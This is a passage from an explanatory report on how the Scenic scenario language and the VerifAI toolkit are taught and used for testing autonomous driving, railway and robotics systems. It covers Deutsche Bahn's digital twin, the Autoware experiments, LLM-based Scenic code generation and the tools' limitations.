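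On October 14, 2021, Fremont, Seshia, Hazem Torfah of Berkeley and Sebastian Junges of Radboud University taught a tutorial at Runtime Verification, a conference on checking systems while they operate. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) included a demonstration that participants could run on their own computers. It used a simple physics simulator that comes with Scenic, so they didn't have to install a large driving simulator.

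About a third of the slides covered a newer use of VerifAI, building a monitor that warns of trouble during operation. The example was TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing system. The developer simulates many runs and keeps only what a real plane could reliably observe, such as the time of day and the type of cloud. VerifAI cuts the runs into short stretches, labels each by whether the plane then stayed close enough to the centerline, and trains a classifier on the labels. When the classifier predicts that the plane will stray too far, a simpler and safer controller takes over from the neural network. This offers some protection against failures that retraining does not remove.

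A later tutorial at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, had nine organizers, including Kim, Seshia, Fremont and Torfah. They planned a hands-on session in which participants would learn the basics of Scenic, write their own applications and connect the language to a simulator of their choice. In October 2024, Torfah, Kim, Fremont and Seshia prepared a talk for ROSCon in Denmark. ROSCon is a meeting of developers who work with the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of open-source robotics software. They end their slides by asking the audience which simulator to connect to Scenic next.

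Neither the slides nor the CVPR listing gives attendance figures or the number of participants who later wrote Scenic programs. The 2020 webinar had a survey that doubled as a mailing list sign-up form, but the slides predate any responses. These events show that the developers kept putting effort into teaching the tools and that conferences gave them opportunities to do so.

### Summer mentoring

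The summer projects left a clearer record, because each participant is supposed to build something. Santa Cruz's open-source program office runs the program, and Fremont and Vin mentor the Scenic projects. UCSC OSPO's *probabilistic programming* (2026), a collection of posts, includes their calls for contributors and one participant's reports. In 2025 they offered five projects of 175 or 350 hours, including a library for aviation scenarios and better documentation for VerifAI.

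That summer a contributor named Sahil connected Scenic to RoboSuite, a framework for simulating robot arms. The work was part of Google Summer of Code, which supports newcomers to open-source software. RoboSuite requires a complete scene from the start, but Scenic needs the exact shape of every object before it can choose positions without collisions. Sahil's interface therefore loads the objects into a temporary RoboSuite scene, reads their shapes, lets Scenic choose the positions, and then builds the final scene. RoboSuite also requires the commands for all robots at once, so the interface collects Scenic's commands at each time step before passing them on.

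By mid-June, Scenic could place objects in RoboSuite. By the end of July, the simulated robot could read its sensors and lift an object, though not consistently. The September prototype included a program that puts a cube at a random place on a table and has the arm find and pick it up. Sahil reported that tasks with one robot ran reliably but some other features worked only intermittently, and called the prototype "not yet production-ready". The reports mention no users outside the project.

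For 2026, Fremont and colleagues offered three projects: extending the driving library, connecting Scenic to another simulator, and finishing a tool that shows users the distribution their program defines. That tool would help with a basic difficulty of the language, since a short program can describe a very large range of scenes and its author may not realize which ones are common.

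## Use by companies and outside researchers, and the limits they meet

In their 2025 call for summer contributors, Fremont and colleagues name Boeing, Meta, Deutsche Bahn and Toyota among the companies that use Scenic. They say it is used in driving, aviation, household robots, railways, shipping and virtual reality, but don't say which companies use it in which fields.

Deutsche Bahn's engineers have published an account of how they use Scenic. The evidence for Boeing, Toyota and Meta is less direct. Two Boeing researchers co-wrote the 2020 study of the taxiing system, which documents a joint research project but not what Boeing has done with Scenic since. Toyota helped fund the 2025 work on searching recorded data, but a company can fund research on a tool without using it. The developers' statement about Meta names no project, so it doesn't show how much the company uses Scenic or for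 what.

### Deutsche Bahn's simulated railway

Deutsche Bahn, Germany's national railway, is developing driverless trains for ordinary lines. Unlike closed metros, these lines have no continuous barrier, so people, animals and fallen trees can end up on the track. Serious incidents are rare, which leaves little real data for training a system to recognize them. The engineers therefore built a "digital twin", a detailed virtual copy of real lines, trains and sensors.

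Sebastian Skibinski, who leads the work on emergencies, describes the project in an interview, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Digital Twin for Fully Automated Rail Operations* (2025). He mentions a scenario language that both people and machines can read, but doesn't name it. The interview links to a trade-journal article that does. In *Digitaler Zwilling des Bahnbetriebs* (2025), Schuchmann, Castillo and colleagues, including Skibinski, identify the language as Scenic and explain how they use it:

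1. An engineer describes a situation in words, such as a flooded track.
2. The team turns the description into a Scenic program, with ranges for whatever can vary.
3. Software draws values from those ranges, using uniform or normal distributions.
4. It then builds a 3D scene from each set of values, adding the map, the train, the weather and the time of day.
5. Omniverse, a simulation platform from the chipmaker Nvidia, calculates what the train's cameras and laser sensors would record.

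The system stores each Scenic program, and the values drawn from it, alongside the test results. The programs therefore also document the tests, and an engineer can trace any result back to its scenario, as European railway safety standards require.

Skibinski says that staging 50 scenarios on a real test track takes about two weeks. Simulating 50 takes about four hours, at about five minutes each, and two weeks of continuous running would produce about 4,000 simulations. The team was using four servers with eight graphics processors each.

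The article is good evidence that an industrial team chose Scenic and built it into its own process. But Schuchmann and colleagues don't mention VerifAI, and they report no results for systems trained on the simulated data. The work is also part of a publicly funded development project, and in mid-2025 the team was still studying how to turn the simulation into a qualified product.

Other simulation work at Deutsche Bahn may not involve Scenic. In *Perform simulation with initial implementation of the Data Factory* (2025), Neumaier, Garcia Olivares and colleagues report on a European project with the French railway SNCF. They placed a van, a shopping cart, a rock and some pallets on a virtual stretch of Hamburg track. They list an Omniverse application and several other programs, but not Scenic. The team may not have needed Scenic for four fixed obstacles, or Deutsche Bahn may have started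 using it after the first version of the report, which dates from August 2024.

### Connecting Scenic to Autoware

Researchers at other universities have also had to build their own connections to Scenic. In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) of Saitama University in Japan tested whether a self-driving car has fewer collisions when it receives data from roadside sensors about vehicles hidden behind buildings. They ran Autoware, an open-source driving system also used on real vehicles, in the AWSIM simulator, and used Scenic to set up each situation and control the other cars.

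Scenic could not read Autoware's maps because it supports the OpenDRIVE format and Autoware uses Lanelet2. Ito and Azumi wrote a converter that turns each lane into a shape Scenic can use and records the direction of traffic. They also wrote an interpreter so that Autoware's test software could run Scenic programs. The simulator now waits for Scenic before each time step, which keeps the two programs synchronized.

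In their first experiment, the researchers compared two versions of an intersection with a blind corner. In the loose version, the other car started anywhere on its approach lane and set off after a random delay. In the tight version, it started near the intersection and set off as the ego car approached. They counted a run as an edge case if the cars came within 3 seconds of a collision, assuming constant speed and direction, or crossed the same point less than 2 seconds apart. In 25 runs each, the loose version produced 10 edge cases and the tight version produced 20. The average time to find one fell from 260 seconds with the loose version to 110 with the tight version.

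The researchers achieved this improvement by writing their knowledge of where trouble was likely into the program, not by using a better search method. The other car was also faster in the tight version, averaging 11.5 meters per second against 7.5.

The second experiment tested the roadside sensors, with another car ignoring a traffic signal. Autoware collided in 39 of 50 runs without the sensor data and in 20 of 50 with it. A real system would probably help less, because the simulator supplied the exact position of every hidden car, with no delays or lost messages. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the simulated cars never gave way. In several cases, Autoware slowed for a distant car that the sensors had reported, and a closer one then drove into its path.

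### The rival standard, OpenSCENARIO

Ito and Azumi also explain why they chose Scenic over OpenSCENARIO, the car industry's standard for describing test scenarios. In OpenSCENARIO 1.x, a file describes one fixed scenario. Version 2.0 added constraints, so one description can cover a family of scenarios, as in Scenic. Ito and Azumi still consider Scenic better suited to random sampling, because its core language includes probability distributions and soft constraints. They also find Scenic easier to read and learn, partly because it builds on Python. They consider OpenSCENARIO 1.x wordy, and version 2.0 hard to learn and still changing.

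This is an informed opinion, not a test result, because they did not have people write the same scenarios in both languages. Their project also shows a practical advantage of the OpenSCENARIO standard, since Autoware's test software already accepted OpenSCENARIO files, while Scenic needed a new interpreter and a map converter. A company whose suppliers and tools already use OpenSCENARIO would face similar work to adopt Scenic, and might reasonably decide that Scenic's convenience is not worth it.

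### Getting a language model to write the program

Even a short Scenic program can be hard to write. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), of Macquarie University in Sydney, point out in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* that writing one takes knowledge of the field and careful control of how each vehicle behaves. They wanted to turn US crash reports into simulations, but language models that write Scenic directly often make syntax errors or add details that are not in the reports.

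The researchers solved this by having GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fill in a form. The model reads the written summary, the sketch of the crash and the relevant traffic rules, then records the weather, the road type, what each vehicle did and which rule someone broke. It checks its answers against the report, and an ordinary program puts them into a Scenic template. The researchers call the form "Extended Scenic", but it is a simpler layer on top of the language.

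They compared the model's answers for 50 crashes with forms people had filled in. The model was right every time about the weather, time of day and road, and 97% to 98% of the time about the vehicles and the rules. These scores are mostly for broad categories such as "cloudy" or "turn left". Speeds and exact paths, which matter greatly in a crash, are harder to recover from a report.

Safa and colleagues then generated 2,000 random variations of each scenario and ran the simulations with Autoware driving. They report that the simulations consistently reproduced the intended traffic violations. But some of those violations were part of the original crash. In one case, a car's brakes had failed, so the scenario forced it into the intersection. Reproducing such a violation shows that the simulation resembles the report, but not that Autoware has a fault.

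In *Chat2Scenic* (2026), Gao, Miao and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and University College London built a chatbot that uses a language model to write Scenic code from a description. The chatbot splits the description into parts and writes the code for one part at a time. It starts with the map and weather, then adds the road layout, the ego car, each other object and the conditions for ending the run. At each step, the chatbot gives the model the code written so far and similar pieces from Scenic's official examples.

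The researchers tested the chatbot on 123 descriptions from UN vehicle regulations, US crash data and a driving-software competition. They counted how many programs ran in the simulator, and a person then scored how well each working program matched its description. The overall score is the product of the two figures. All results below are for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. ChatScene and NL2Scenic are earlier systems for the same task.

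| Method | Programs that ran | Match with description, if the program ran | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 0% | – | 0% |
| NL2Scenic | 16.3% | 66.8% | 10.9% |
| ChatScene | 30.1% | 36.7% | 11.0% |
| Chat2Scenic | 76.4% | 76.1% | 58.2% |

Instructions and examples helped a lot, but adding Scenic's written documentation to the best version reduced the share of programs that ran to 56.9%. The five smaller open models tested produced almost no working programs. Newer models have since replaced those in this comparison and may need less help.

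A program that runs can still describe the wrong situation. Even in the best version, the vehicles and other objects matched the description only 58% of the time, compared with 96% for the weather and time of day. Driving tests usually focus on moving objects, so the user still has to read the code or watch the simulation to check the program, which takes some of the knowledge the chatbot is supposed to replace.

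Gao and colleagues list five earlier systems that generate Scenic programs from text, so this has become a small research area. Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, one of Scenic's initial developers, co-authored one of the five, ScenicNL, so not all of this work is outside adoption.

### Missing situations and invented probabilities

Even when scenarios are easier to program, people still have to decide what to test. A scenario program covers only situations that someone thought to describe. Skibinski notes that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. Ten features with five values each give almost 10 million combinations. At five minutes per simulation, running them one after another would take about 93 years.

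One partial answer is to take situations from records. SNCF's contributors to the railway project used train drivers' accounts and incident reports, and discussed including a giraffe that had escaped from a zoo. Safa and colleagues drew on a database of 2,538 crashes. These records are better than imagination alone, but they mostly cover what has gone wrong for human drivers. A neural network can fail in situations that people find easy. Tests with VerifAI, for example, showed that one network overlooked traffic cones in front of an orange vehicle. Random variation within a scenario will expose such a fault only if the program varies the right feature.

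Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In the 2021 IEEE contest, every parallel-parking run broke a distance rule that made little sense for parking. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 19 driving rules that users can rank differently for different situations. A car that crosses a lane marking to avoid a cyclist can then score differently from one that hits the cyclist. Scenic describes the situations, and the researchers added the rules, the rankings and a measure of how badly a car breaks each rule.

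Chang and colleagues combine the results by giving each rule a weight of 2 to the power *m*, where *m* is the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A collision breaks the top rule and scores 8, while breaking all the others scores 6, so a collision outweighs any combination of lesser faults. They report that their rules agree well with people's judgments of driving and that the benchmark exposes failures in existing driving programs.

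The choice of measure still affects the outcome. If the score for keeping clear of other vehicles depends on the closest approach, a car does best by avoiding any single near miss. If the score instead adds up every moment spent too close, a car that stays slightly too close for a long time can do worse.

ScenicRules comes largely from the group that created Scenic, so it is not evidence of outside adoption. Seshia, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and one of the two lead authors are at Berkeley, and the other two authors are at Iowa State University. Nissan helped fund the work.

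Another limit is that the probabilities in a Scenic program don't have to match those on the road. In the Saitama experiment, the same intersection produced edge cases in 40% or 80% of runs, depending on where and when the other car started. Neither figure is an estimate of how often such encounters happen in traffic. In the crash-report project, if a report gives no speed, the software assumes 10 meters per second, which the template can vary between 8 and 12. If the report doesn't give the other vehicle's direction, the software assumes it was coming the opposite way, because that is the riskiest arrangement.

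These choices are reasonable for finding faults, since a tester looking for failures should include more dangerous situations than a driver would normally meet. However, the resulting failure rate is not a measure of safety unless the tester uses realistic frequencies or corrects for the extra dangerous cases afterward. The same caution applies to ScenicProver's guarantees.

### Slow simulations and unfinished parts

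Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that running thousands of simulations can take a very long time. Sometimes the simulator is slow, and sometimes Scenic is slow to find scenes that satisfy all the constraints. In the Saitama project, the simulator and driving software caused the delay. Scenic generated a scene in less than 0.1 seconds, even with 16 other cars, while a complete run took between 103 and 155 seconds on average. Restarting AWSIM and Autoware between runs was a major source of delay. A faster version of Scenic would have saved almost no time there, though it could help when constraints are stricter.

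Detailed sensor data take up storage and slow simulations. In the railway project with SNCF, a 30-second recording could take up 24 gigabytes, and Neumaier and colleagues lowered the camera resolution because the full version slowed the simulation too much. Adding hardware helps because separate simulations can run at the same time. Skibinski's team can do this, but a small university group may not be able to afford it. In 2025, the Scenic developers still listed making simulations easier to run in parallel as a project for a summer contributor.

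They also list gaps in what Scenic can represent. Scenic 3.0 handles three-dimensional objects, but in 2025 its driving library still treated roads as flat and discarded the height information in map files. As a result, an overpass appeared to overlap the road below it, and users could not properly test driving on hills. The group had mostly run aviation experiments with one aircraft at a time and had no general library for describing flight paths and air traffic.

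VerifAI's developers described its documentation, ease of use and development infrastructure as "relatively poor compared to Scenic". They wanted tutorials, automatic checks on new code and a reliable way to handle users' problem reports. This may be one reason outside projects tend to adopt Scenic without the full VerifAI toolkit. Safa and colleagues use VerifAI's ranges to vary speeds and distances, but neither Deutsche Bahn's engineers nor Ito and Azumi describe using it.

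Outside users have filled some of the other gaps themselves. The 2025 list of simulators that a summer contributor might connect to Scenic included Omniverse and AWSIM. Deutsche Bahn's engineers had their own way to connect Scenic to Omniverse by June of that year, and Ito and Azumi have published the code that connects Scenic to AWSIM.
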